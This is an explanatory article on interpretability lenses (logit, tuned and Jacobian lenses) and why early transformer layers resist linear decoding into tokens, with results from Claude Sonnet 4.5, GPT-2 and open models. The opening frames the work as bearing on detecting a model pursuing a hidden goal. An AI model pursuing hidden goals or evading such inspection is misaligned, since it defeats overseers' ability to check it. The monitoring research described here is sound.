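# Why early transformer layers resist stable linear decoding into output space

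## How a transformer's hidden layers are read as words

Large language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before producing each token, the model passes its input through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and ends with a score for every token in its vocabulary. Those final scores are easy to read as words, but the layers in between pass along long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning in words. Since 2020, interpretability researchers have used tools called lenses to translate these numbers into ranked lists of tokens. For example, partway through a question about a planet, "Mars" tops the list although the word occurs in neither the question nor the answer. In roughly the first third of the layers, though, the lists are mostly junk. Researchers disagree about why, and the answer bears on how early in a model's computation anyone could detect that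 it is pursuing a hidden goal.

### From tokens to scores

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer starts by looking up a vector for each token of the text. In the largest version of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which this line of work began, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each vector has 1,600 entries. From then on the model keeps one vector per token position, the residual stream, and every layer reads it and adds to it. A layer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at "is" can come to reflect "planet" and "Sun". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately. Write h for the hidden state, meaning the residual-stream vector as it enters some layer, and F(h) for what that layer computes. The vector that leaves the layer is then

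h + F(h)

No layer replaces the vector outright, so the final vector is the hidden state at any layer you care to pick, plus everything that the later layers add:

h_final = h + (all later updates)

The model first normalizes h_final, rescaling it to a standard size. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token, to give each token a score, or logit. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities without changing their order.

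Many recent models normalize a vector z as Γz / r(z), where r(z) is the root-mean-square size of z and Γ is a fixed gain for each entry. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that r(z) divides every token's score by the same positive number, so it cannot affect which token ranks first. Apart from that shared factor, the token scores are a linear function of the final vector.

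### Three ways to skip the remaining layers

To read a hidden state from the middle of the model, one has to put something in place of the layers that have not run yet. The oldest lens puts nothing there. It comes from nostalgebraist's blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020), which took hidden states from inside GPT-2 and sent them through the final step as if they were finished:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

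The readouts made sense after the first few layers, which sometimes produced nonsense. The next layers gave shallow guesses with the right part of speech, and later layers gave better guesses. For the text "GPT-3, an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" at one depth before converging on the correct "oregressive".

According to the post, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform exactly the same computation, but the logit lens would produce gibberish. The post includes two possible reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds to the vector, so it can easily learn to leave most of the vector unchanged. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones. nostalgebraist also cautioned that the lens shows only part of what the hidden state contains.

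On several later models the logit lens did badly, and Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, proposed a repair. If the later updates do not average out to zero, then dropping them shifts the vector away from anything the unembedding normally receives, so the tuned lens adds a learned vector b. Different layers may also lay out the same content differently, so it applies a learned matrix A as well:

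tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

Each layer gets its own A and b, with A starting as the identity matrix. Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts A and b to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's output and the model's final output. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, dates from July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built it at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. It trains nothing. It uses the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives that records how each entry of the final vector moves when each entry of h moves a little. For one text, a small change δ in h changes the final vector by about the Jacobian times δ. Gurnee and colleagues compute this for every source position t and every target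 position t′ from there onward, over a thousand sequences of 128 tokens, and average the lot into one matrix J per layer:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

The Jacobian for a single text reflects both the model's general tendency to put a concept into words and how the concept is used in that text. Averaging Jacobians over many texts is meant to keep the general tendency.

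A derivative is accurate only for small changes, but the lens multiplies the whole hidden state by J. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single Jacobian is accurate over a smaller range where the function it approximates curves sharply. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adds that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. For example, if half of all texts turn a direction to the left and half turn it to the right, the average does neither. The result also depends on where the averaging is done. J stops at the residual stream, before normalization. *REVEAL* (2026), which uses the lens on records of AI agents at work, points out that averaging the derivatives of the token scores would be a different operation, because the derivative of normalization varies with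 the text.

The choice of token positions to average over can also matter. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from leaving out the first few tokens of each sequence. But in *J Lens* (2026), an attempted replication posted on the forum LessWrong, skipping the first 32 positions on GPT-2 improved the median rank at early layers from 8,320 to 408. That was still about a hundred times worse than the plain logit lens, so the J-lens does not outperform the logit lens on every model.

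If J is the identity matrix I, then J h = h and the J-lens formula becomes the logit-lens formula. The tuned lens also reduces to the logit lens when A = I and b = 0. The lenses agree near the output because J is close to I there, up to an overall scale that normalization removes. Since h_final is h plus all later updates, its derivative with respect to h at a single position is I plus the derivatives of those updates. With only a layer or two left, the second term is small. Near the input, it includes the derivatives of updates from almost every layer.

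The readouts therefore mean different things, even when they look alike. A logit-lens list shows what the model would output if every later layer added nothing. A tuned-lens list predicts the model's final output. A J-lens list contains the tokens that the activation tends to make more likely across contexts, either immediately or later in the text. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the J-lens to check whether models recognize dangerous requests, warns against reading this list as a next-token prediction.

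### One question, three readouts

To complete the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" with "red" by reasoning, a model must first identify the planet as Mars. "Mars" is an intermediate concept, meaning one the model must work out along the way that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The prompt's wording comes from the test questions in *R-Lens* (2026), an Alignment Forum post that proposes a modified J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on a question with the same steps.

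Layers are numbered from 0 to 100 by their percentage depth in the model. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts are coherent from about 38 to 92 percent, a band called the workspace layers. In one example, the J-lens's top word is "color" at the start of the band, then "Mars", and then "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58 percent it gives fragments like "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from 38 percent onward, with "Mars" lower on its list, if at all. In the last few layers, all three give the model's actual next token.

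The tuned lens may find the answer 38 percent of the way through Sonnet 4.5's layers by guessing from the prompt, before the model has worked it out. The lens is trained to match the model's final output, and the words "the color of" already indicate that a color will follow, so it can score well by picking the most likely color. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the result this way, and they see the same skipping on other prompts. Even when the tuned lens predicts the final answer well, it is unsuitable for finding out what a model has worked out so far.

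Below the workspace layers, the J-lens and the logit lens both return noise. The tuned lens still predicts the output better than the logit lens there, but Gurnee and colleagues found that its matrix A is close to the identity at these depths and that nearly all of the improvement comes from b, which is the same vector for every text. When they removed b, the tuned lens and the logit lens gave almost the same readouts.

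A similar sequence appears in a small open model. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, tests Google's 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at about 62 percent of depth and ranked first for a few layers before body parts such as "legs" replaced it. In the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after about 76 percent of depth, and "eight" at about 85 percent. This is a single prompt, but anyone can rerun it.

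### What stable linear decoding means

All three lenses have the same shape:

softmax(W_U norm(M h + c))

Only the choice of matrix M and vector c differs. Each layer has one M and one c, which stay the same for every text. A layer allows stable linear decoding if some fixed M and c produce top tokens that name what the hidden state holds, and if this works for texts in general, including those not used to fit the map.

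The map has to be the same for every text. For any nonzero hidden state, some matrix sends it to "Mars", so someone who could choose a new matrix for each text could read out whatever they liked. The readout also has to depend on the hidden state. At early layers, the tuned lens includes a contribution that is identical for every text, which makes it perfectly stable but means it carries no information about the hidden state.

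For the J-lens, Ostrow and colleagues measure how consistent the effect of a residual stream direction is across texts. They push the hidden state a little way along the direction in many different texts and record how the final vector changes in each. Their measure, context coherence, is the length of the average change divided by the average length of the changes. It is 1 if the change is identical in every text. For two texts with equally large changes, it is about 0.71 if the changes are at right angles and 0 if they point in opposite directions. A direction with low context coherence can have a strong effect in every text, yet these effects can nearly cancel out in J.

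### Present, readable, used

A noisy readout at some layer leaves open whether the hidden state contains the information, whether a linear map can extract it if so, and whether the model uses it.

A hidden layer can contain information that can't be read linearly. Suppose a model stored a yes-or-no property in whether two entries of a vector, each either 1 or −1, have the same sign. A linear classifier could get at most three of the four sign combinations right. Whether information is readable also depends on the method. A linear probe, a classifier that researchers train on labeled examples to detect one chosen property, can use any direction that works. A lens has to get every token in the vocabulary right using one map and the model's own unembedding, so a probe can succeed at a layer where every lens fails.

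A probe can score well by memorizing which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task in which researchers give word types random labels and see how well the probe learns them. If it learns them easily, its success on the real property means little. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the property is decodable. To learn whether the model relies on the property, researchers have to intervene, for example by ablating the direction the probe found (removing it from the activations) and seeing whether the model's behavior changes.

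A direction that is good for reading information from a hidden state can be useless for steering the model. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) trained probes on six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints, at eight points in training. The probes were almost perfect from the first checkpoint on, scoring at least 0.990, where 0.5 is chance. Xun then pushed the hidden state along each probe's own direction. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, this moved the answer no more reliably than pushes of the same size in random directions. In four, it made the answer worse. Each push was along one direction at one layer, so the null results do not prove that the models ignore the information, which they may pick up along other directions.

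Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of gap with the J-lens, in both directions. Each vocabulary token has a J-lens direction, the row of W_U J that scores it, and the researchers can swap one token's direction for another's inside the model. In one experiment they gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the prompt never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the language, and the author it named changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. Its continuation stayed in fluent Spanish, so the continuation depended on the language of the passage but did not get it from the direction that the lens reads. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers,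 compares this to the way people speak grammatically without thinking about grammar.

Information can also be present and in use without appearing in the readout, and this case matters more for early layers. When Sonnet 4.5 continues text with lines of a regular width, it breaks its own lines at about the right column, so it must be tracking length somehow. Yet no numbers appear in the J-lens readout. When it is asked how long a line is, numbers appear at twenty positions in the prompt. It answers "46", and swapping the forties for the sixties changes the answer to "65". The same swap during ordinary continuation doesn't move the line breaks.

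### Four explanations for the early noise

Somewhere below 38 percent of depth, neither the J-lens nor the logit lens produces a sensible readout about Mars. Gurnee and colleagues left two possibilities open. The J-lens may fail to resolve content that is there, or the early residual stream may hold no content that is linearly accessible, relevant to the output and expressible in words. Because a lens can fail in more than one way, there are four views in all, and several could be true at once.

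- Early layers hold word-like content in different coordinates from the ones the unembedding expects, because of what Belrose and colleagues call representational drift, so a direct readout garbles it.
- Early layers do not yet hold word-like concepts, which would mean that the model has not worked out "Mars" at that depth and no lens could find it.
- The remaining layers are too nonlinear, and treat the same direction too differently from text to text, for any fixed linear map to stand in for them; Yan and colleagues explain the J-lens's early failure by approximation errors that grow with the distance to the output.
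- The concepts are there and a linear map could read them, but the backward pass, the computation that produces the Jacobian by working from the output back to the layer in question, piles up errors that hide them, which is what *R-Lens* argues.

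## What lens readouts show at each depth

Any explanation of the early noise has to fit how readouts change across the whole model. The most detailed record of these changes is for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues computed several J-lens statistics at 25 evenly spaced layers. These layers are about four percentage points of depth apart, so the estimate that the workspace layers start at 38 percent depth is no more exact than that. The wide spacing also makes changes look more abrupt than they are.

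### The J-lens in Sonnet 4.5, layer by layer

A lens always returns a list, whether or not the scores mean anything. Among 100,000 scores drawn at random from a bell curve, the highest would still stand more than four standard deviations above the average, and its token would top the list. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked at the shape of the whole set of scores, using a statistic called excess kurtosis. For the scores s that all tokens receive at one position and layer, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

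excess kurtosis = average of ((s − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

A bell curve has an excess kurtosis of 0. Because the measure uses fourth powers, a handful of tokens with scores far from the rest raise it quickly. Ten tokens at 20 standard deviations, among 100,000 that otherwise follow a bell curve, would bring it to about 15.

Next-token accuracy is the share of positions where the model's first choice for the next token is among the lens's top few tokens. Persistence is how much more often nearby positions share the same top lens token than they do after the researchers shuffle the positions. Shuffling prevents a junk token that ranks first everywhere from raising persistence, because that token would match just as often in the shuffled positions.

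The other two measures in the table below describe the lens's directions, one for each vocabulary token. Effective dimension is the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture a fixed share of the variation among these directions. MLP gain compares the strength of the next MLP block's response to a J-lens direction with its response to a random one.

| Measure | Below about 38% | About 38 to 92% | Last few layers |
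|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | Near 0 | High | Falls |
| Next-token accuracy | Near 0 | Small step up, then a slow rise | Jumps steeply |
| Persistence of the top token | Near the shuffled baseline | Rises sharply to a peak | Falls back toward the baseline |
| Effective dimension | Small | Rises sharply, to most of the residual stream | Rises again, by less |
| MLP gain | About 1 | Up to about 10 | Falls |

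In the last few layers, accuracy jumps while persistence falls. By then the readout has switched from the subject of the passage to the next token, which usually changes from position to position. Gurnee and colleagues call the three stretches of layers sensory, workspace and motor.

The same three stretches appear when they compare layers with one another. For each layer, take the table K of inner products between all pairs of J-lens directions, after centering. The similarity of layers a and b, known as centered kernel alignment, is then

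similarity(a, b) = ⟨K_a, K_b⟩ / (‖K_a‖ ‖K_b‖)

where ⟨K_a, K_b⟩ multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. The value is 1 if the tokens stand in the same relations to each other at both layers, even if one layer's directions are a rotated or rescaled copy of the other's. In Sonnet 4.5, a plot of all pairs of layers has three bright blocks: one for roughly the first third of the model, a long one in the middle and a small one at the end. In some other models the change is more gradual, or a block contains smaller blocks.

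Gurnee and colleagues also counted how many J-lens directions are active at once. They approximated each hidden state by a sum of J-lens directions with positive weights, adding directions until the next one helped no more than a random direction would. The count is near zero through the first third of the layers and levels off at a median of about 25 in the workspace layers. Even there, the active directions never account for more than 10 percent of the variance in the hidden state beyond what random directions explain, so the J-lens shows only a small part of the residual stream at the depths where it works best.

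### Early token directions collapse into a small subspace

The effective dimension puts a hard limit on what an early readout can contain. To see why, take an extreme case in which the J-lens directions differ from one another only along a single line. Token t then has the direction

v_t = v̄ + a_t u

where v̄ and u are the same for every token. Apart from the shared normalization factor, its score is

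⟨v_t, h⟩ = ⟨v̄, h⟩ + a_t ⟨u, h⟩

The first term cannot affect the ranking. The second ranks the tokens by a_t if ⟨u, h⟩ is positive and in reverse if it is negative, so this lens could return only two lists, whatever the text. With more dimensions, more lists are possible, but they still depend on a few numbers, and the rest of the hidden state has no effect on which token ranks first.

The collapse comes from J, since the unembedding W_U is the same at every layer. When J is close to the identity near the output, the J-lens directions are as spread out as the rows of W_U. Far from the output, either each text's Jacobian flattens most directions, or the Jacobians differ so much between texts that they cancel when averaged.

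Every measure so far uses the same J, so their agreement on 38 percent is weaker evidence than it seems. A degenerate J would distort all of them. For example, if J's directions collapse into a small subspace, no sum of them can approximate a hidden state that lies mostly outside it, while random directions can. That collapse alone could bring the count of active directions close to zero.

The same caution applies to a comparison with the model's weights. Gurnee and colleagues searched for the direction that best matched each MLP neuron's weights, using a pool that was half J-lens directions and half directions from neurons in adjacent layers. The best match was a J-lens direction for roughly 15 percent of neurons before the workspace layers and 60 to 65 percent within them, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. A collapsed set of J-lens directions contains few distinct directions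 to match, which would lower the early figure regardless of what the model was doing.

Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the J-lens "fails to resolve content that is in fact present" or the early layers hold no such content. If the content is present, it may be encoded in a geometry that J does not capture because the early layers are so far from the output. If it is absent, concepts that the model could put into words may need several layers of processing to form. The block pattern shows that the early layers form a separate group, but Gurnee and colleagues write that it "does not distinguish between these two accounts".

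Two measurements made without the lens also give some evidence of a boundary. When researchers blended the embeddings of two words, the hidden state began to settle on one of the two at about the same depth. The model's weights also change there. Some directions get a much stronger response from certain attention heads than from others. For the output directions of MLP neurons, this unevenness rises moderately above the level for random directions at the start of the workspace layers and soon drops back. So something in Sonnet 4.5 itself probably changes near 38 percent depth, but these results don't show whether there is anything word-like to read before then.

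### The J-lens loses on GPT-2

If the J-lens corrects for changes between layers, it should beat the logit lens where the logit lens is weakest. The attempted replication on GPT-2, posted on LessWrong, found the opposite. It tested the two smallest versions, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. On 60 prompts not used to fit the lens, it recorded how high each lens ranked the model's top prediction for the next token. The J-lens had the worse median rank at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. The exception was the medium model's first layer, where both medians were about 220 and differed by one place.

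In the small model, the J-lens's median rank was 11,184 at the first layer and reached single digits only at the last, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. The first J-lens fit used only 30 sequences, compared with a thousand for Sonnet 4.5, but a second fit on 150 changed almost nothing. Too little data is unlikely to explain so large a gap, since Gurnee and colleagues found that on Sonnet 4.5 the J-lens outperformed both of the methods they compared it with, even when fitted on as few as 10 sequences.

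A second test scored the tokens at the next five positions, which should suit the J-lens better because J averages over effects on later text. In the small model, the J-lens gave these tokens log-probabilities 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did at every distance (8 nats is a factor of about 3,000 in probability). In the medium model, the gap grew from 5.0 nats at the nearest position to 7.3 at the farthest.

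Ranks like these can overstate how well a lens works, because a lens can do fairly well by favoring common tokens. Both lenses end by adding the same token-specific constant to each token's score, and across 300,000 tokens of text this constant had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. In the replication, removing the constant worsened the first-layer rank from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. A random ordering of GPT-2's vocabulary would give a median rank of about 25,000, so the early J-lens did worse than chance without the constant.

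Ranks can be misleading, as shown by another variant that kept only the largest 1 percent of J's entries. Judged by rank, the J-lens seemed to do better at 7 of 11 layers, but only nine different tokens topped its lists across all 60 prompts, and they were generic filler such as commas. Most of the remaining entries came from two coordinates of the residual stream where GPT-2 is known to have abnormally large values.

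The choice of positions made the largest real difference. Leaving out only the first 16 positions of each sequence, rather than 32, was enough to bring the typical early rank down to 1,937, but the J-lens lost at every layer whether 16 or 32 positions were left out. Early positions can have so much influence partly because they have the most text after them. In a 128-token sequence, the first 32 positions supply 44 percent of all pairs of a source position and a target position at or after it. A similar change did not help on Sonnet 4.5, so the problem may be specific to GPT-2 or to how the replication fitted its lens.

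A mistake in the code is possible but hard to check for from outside. The replication confirmed that its J-lens reduces to the logit lens when J is the identity, and that its derivatives are accurate to about one part in a million. Neither check would catch a wrong choice of what to average. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a collection of lenses for 24 checkpoints of an open model, records four wrong attempts that all gave plausible numbers. In one, the code took the vector entering a block instead of the one leaving it. The resulting lens had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a published lens, so the difference could be mistaken for noise. Anthropic's reference code skips the first four positions and the last one, and it stops one block short of the output. Gurnee and colleagues stopped at the same point for Sonnet 4.5 because including the final block sometimes made the readouts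 noisier.

Even if the GPT-2 numbers are right, they measure how well the J-lens does something its designers say it does badly. Gurnee and colleagues report that on Sonnet 4.5 the J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next-token distribution, and is worse than the logit lens through most of the network. They regard this as a strength because a lens that anticipates the output can skip the steps that lead to it.

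In their own comparison, they used six sets of prompts whose intermediate concepts they already knew, and checked whether each concept appeared among a lens's top tokens at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and word associations, and substantial on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and typing errors. The GPT-2 replication didn't include this kind of test, so it counts against the J-lens as a general-purpose correction for early layers but provides little evidence about whether the lens can find intermediate concepts. Such a test would also need a model that can do the reasoning, and GPT-2 may be too small.

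In the replication, even after the correction for frequency, the logit lens placed GPT-2's final prediction in the top 2 percent of the vocabulary at the first layer. Some information about the output is therefore readable there without any map, so direct readouts fail completely in the first third of the layers in some transformers but not in all.

### Results on other open models

Larger open models match Sonnet 4.5 more closely. *JLence*, an independent reproduction on a laptop, fitted J-lenses to two models from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Google's Gemma family. One test used a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The table gives the depths at which "Paris" appeared in the J-lens readout and the depth at which the logit lens stopped returning noise.

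| Model | J-lens rank of "Paris" | Depth of that J-lens readout | Logit lens readable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 to 4 | 25 to 46% | About 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 to 61 | 29 to 36% | About 79% |
| Gemma-2-2b | About 89 | 27 to 31% | About 69% |
| Gemma-2-9b | First | 60% | 74% |

In the smallest model, "France" topped the J-lens list at about 21 percent of depth. The Eiffel Tower is directly associated with both France and Paris, and a lens could pick up that association before the model had used the rest of the question. The early readout therefore does not show that the model had already worked out the country. A prompt whose answer has no direct link to its opening words would be a better test of onset.

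*JLence* also measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's own. On both Qwen models and on Gemma-2-9b, agreement follows the same pattern as on Sonnet 4.5. It starts near zero, rises slowly, then jumps to full agreement. In the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the logit lens did as well as the J-lens or better. In the 7-billion-parameter model, at about 68 percent of depth, the J-lens matched the model's top token 11 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the logit lens. Together with the GPT-2 result, this could mean that the J-lens needs a fairly large model to show an advantage. But these models differ in training data and design as well as size, and on next-token prediction the J-lens is behind again in Sonnet 4.5.

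In the widest comparison, *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) fitted J-lenses to nine models that accept images as well as text, three sizes each of Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma 3. They gave the models 100 questions about images and checked whether each model's final answer token appeared among the lens's top eight. In all nine, it rarely did in the early layers of the language part, and the rate rose mainly within the layers they had identified as the workspace. They had chosen those layers partly from readout curves, which explains some of the match but not the weak early readouts.

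The collapse of the token directions varies more across models. In Qwen and DeepSeek, much as in Sonnet 4.5, the effective dimension rises sharply near the start of the workspace. In Gemma, it stays low through much of the model, yet the readouts still improve sharply. The dimension rises mainly near the output in the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma and stays low throughout the 12-billion-parameter version.

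So a readout can still be useful when the effective dimension is low. This may be because Huang and Wang define effective dimension as the share of dimensions needed to hold 90 percent of the squared length of the centered token directions. If one dimension held 95 percent, the measure would be at its minimum, but the remaining dimensions could still tell many tokens apart. The collapse in Sonnet 4.5 therefore makes a failure of the lens plausible but does not prove that it causes the noise.

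Results from the same models suggest that early-layer readouts are not just noise and can yield words that are already in the input. While a model described a picture of a kite, a cat and a suitcase, the word "suitcase" was readable in the workspace before the model wrote it. Once the word was part of the text, it also became more readable in the layers below the workspace. The evidence is this one worked example and a similar one with a longer list of objects.

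The other result comes from models that process an image with a separate network, the vision encoder, before passing it to the language layers. In some of these models, including the two larger Qwen3-VL versions, the names of objects in the image became more readable toward the end of the encoder, less readable at the start of the language layers, and then more readable again. The information that later layers used to recover the names had to pass through the early language layers, where the names were less readable to the lens.

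The encoder is also farther from the output than the early language layers, so distance alone cannot explain the dip. However, the comparison is slightly uneven because the encoder's lens averages over image patches only, while the lens for the language layers gives equal weight to image, text and formatting tokens. A single map for all three may be worse at reading images.

### Whether the onset varies with size and architecture

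The 38 percent figure is for one model. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their key results on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but they left open how the workspace scales with model size. Results from the open models do not resolve this question. In the Eiffel Tower test, the four models reached different ranks at different depths, so the table does not show a common starting depth. In Gemma 3 4B, "spiders" did not appear in the J-lens readout until about 62 percent depth, but this is only one concept, and coherent readouts may begin earlier.

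Architecture or training seems to affect at least the shape of the transition. The effective dimension changes with depth differently in Gemma than in Qwen and DeepSeek. Size does not explain the difference, because the middle-sized Gemma 3 model differs from the others in its family.

Averaging over too little text may also cause some of the early noise. In *JLence*, the shallowest readable layers were noisy with small samples and visibly cleaner with a larger sample from Wikipedia. Gurnee and colleagues saw only modest gains beyond 10 sequences on Sonnet 4.5, but their score counted a concept as found if it appeared at any layer, so it could miss an improvement confined to the early ones. More text is unlikely to remove the three stretches altogether, since Huang and Wang found the same broad pattern in Qwen3-VL-8B across different sample sizes.

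For Olmo 3 7B, two lenses that each used a different set of 25 documents agreed closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.987 after subtracting the identity part of J, which passes h through unchanged. Without that subtraction, even a randomly initialized model has a similarity of 0.51 to the trained one. But the measurement was at about 63 percent of depth, where J should be easier to estimate than near the input.

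A proper comparison would choose one threshold, such as a given excess kurtosis, and find the depth at which each model crosses it. Much of the material needed for this already exists. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes fitted lenses for models of up to 122 billion parameters, some of them mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. *jspace lenses* covers five more Gemma and Qwen models.

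## How small changes grow, shrink and rotate across layers

The early token directions in Sonnet 4.5 collapse into a small subspace, possibly because each text's Jacobian already shrinks most directions. Whether it does so depends on how the effects of dozens of layers combine.

### One factor for each layer

Take a single token position first and leave out attention to other positions. Layer k turns the hidden state h_k into h_k + F_k(h_k). If h_k moves by a small amount δ, the output moves by δ plus the resulting change in F_k:

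change after layer k ≈ (I + D_k) δ

Here D_k is the matrix of derivatives of F_k at h_k. The next layer multiplies this by its own factor, so the Jacobian from layer l to the last layer L is a product:

J_text = (I + D_L) ⋯ (I + D_{l+1}) (I + D_l)

The earliest layer stands on the right because it acts first. For two layers the product is

I + D_1 + D_2 + D_2 D_1

Each term represents a route the change can take around both layers, through one, or through both. Twenty layers give about a million routes, and only one of them bypasses every layer.

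Most current models normalize the residual stream before each block reads it, an arrangement called pre-normalization. D_k is then the derivative of the block times the derivative of the normalization. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, write out both parts for a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters. Normalization divides by the size of the hidden state, so its derivative gets smaller as the residual stream gets longer (it also deletes the part of a change that points along the hidden state itself). For a gated MLP block, the kind in this model, the derivative is

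W_down [diag(s) W_up + diag(d) W_gate]

The three W matrices are weights, so they are the same for every text. The vector s measures how far each neuron's gate is open, and d measures how strongly the neuron's output responds when the gate moves. Both vectors depend on the hidden state, so the Jacobian differs from text to text.

### Attention carries changes to later positions

In an attention head, the output at each position is a weighted average of vectors from that position and earlier ones. The weights A depend on the hidden states X, so a small change δX has two effects:

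change in output = (change in A) X W + A (δX) W

W stands for the head's value and output matrices combined. The first term is the change in where the head attends, and it vanishes only if each position puts all its attention on a single other position. The second term carries the change itself to every position that attends to the changed one. Jaca and colleagues found that attention in their model was spread out, with entropy at 40 to 80 percent of the maximum, so both terms were active.

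A position cannot attend to later ones, so a change at position t can affect only t and the positions after it. The Jacobian from t to a later position t′ sums over every path between them, and each path contributes a product of one factor per layer. In a 60-layer model, a change can reach the next position by 60 paths, since the jump can happen at any layer. There are 1,830 paths to the position two ahead and about 340 billion to the position ten ahead.

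### What singular values measure

The vectors of length 1 form a sphere, and a matrix turns that sphere into an ellipsoid. The singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. Each singular value links an input direction to an output direction, which can be at any angle to each other. The condition number is the longest axis divided by the shortest.

Suppose a matrix maps (x, y) to (0.5y, 3x). Its singular values are 3 and 0.5, so its condition number is 6. Applying the matrix twice gives (1.5x, 1.5y), because each coordinate is tripled in one step and halved in the other. Every vector keeps its direction and becomes 1.5 times as long, so the condition number of the two steps together is 1.

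The singular values of a product therefore depend on the directions as well as on the singular values of its factors.

### Small differences compound

Now suppose that every layer multiplies one direction by 1.05 and another by 0.95.

| Layers | Gain of the first direction | Gain of the second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.60 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 4.32 | 0.21 | 20 |
| 60 | 18.7 | 0.046 | 405 |

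Each layer here changes the relative strength of the two directions only slightly, but after 60 layers one direction is 405 times as strong as the other. Early layers have the most layers after them, so their Jacobians to the output can become the most uneven.

The example assumes that every layer stretches the same direction. If every layer also swaps the two directions, both end up at 0.93 of their original length after 60 layers and the ratio is 1. If every layer turns them by a new random angle, the ratio after 60 layers is typically about 2. The logarithm of the ratio then follows a random walk, so it grows with the square root of the number of layers rather than in proportion to it.

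### Random networks: dynamical isometry

Signal propagation theory studies this compounding in networks with random weights. Researchers originally developed it because very deep networks would not train unless their starting weights let signals through.

*Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) analyzes networks without skip connections, in which each layer replaces its input instead of adding to it. If χ is the mean squared singular value of one layer, the mean for L layers is χ^L. With 60 layers, χ = 1.1 gives about 300 and χ = 0.9 gives about 0.002, so designers aim for χ = 1. Even then, individual singular values can be far from 1. The paper calls the stronger condition, in which every singular value is close to 1, dynamical isometry.

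Take a network with no nonlinear functions at all. If its weight matrices are orthogonal, meaning that they only rotate and reflect, every singular value is exactly 1 at any depth. If the weights are independent Gaussian numbers, the largest squared singular value is

(L + 1)^(L+1) / L^L ≈ e L

For 60 layers, the largest value in the spectrum is about 164, while the mean stays at 1 and the smallest value is 0. The spectrum widens even though each layer's directions are unrelated to the previous layer's. With thousands of dimensions, random rotation therefore slows the spread but does not prevent it.

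Nonlinear functions make isometry harder to achieve. Pennington and colleagues showed that networks with ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, cannot achieve it, while networks with saturating functions can if their weights are orthogonal. Skip connections make it much easier. *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* (2018) shows that random residual networks can achieve isometry with any activation function. The paper also points out that eigenvalues are a poor guide to singular values in these networks' Jacobians.

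### Random networks: attention makes positions alike

In writing on transformers, "rank collapse" usually means that the hidden states at different positions become copies of one another, not that a Jacobian has few strong directions.

*Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) uses a simplified model with random weights in which every position attends equally to all positions. Each attention block therefore adds the same vector everywhere, a random transformation of the average hidden state. This leaves the differences between positions unchanged but doubles the squared length of the average, because the added vector is as long as the average and, in expectation, at right angles to it. After 12 such blocks, the average's squared length has grown by a factor of 4,096 relative to that of the differences. The MLP blocks scale both equally, so they don't change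 this ratio.

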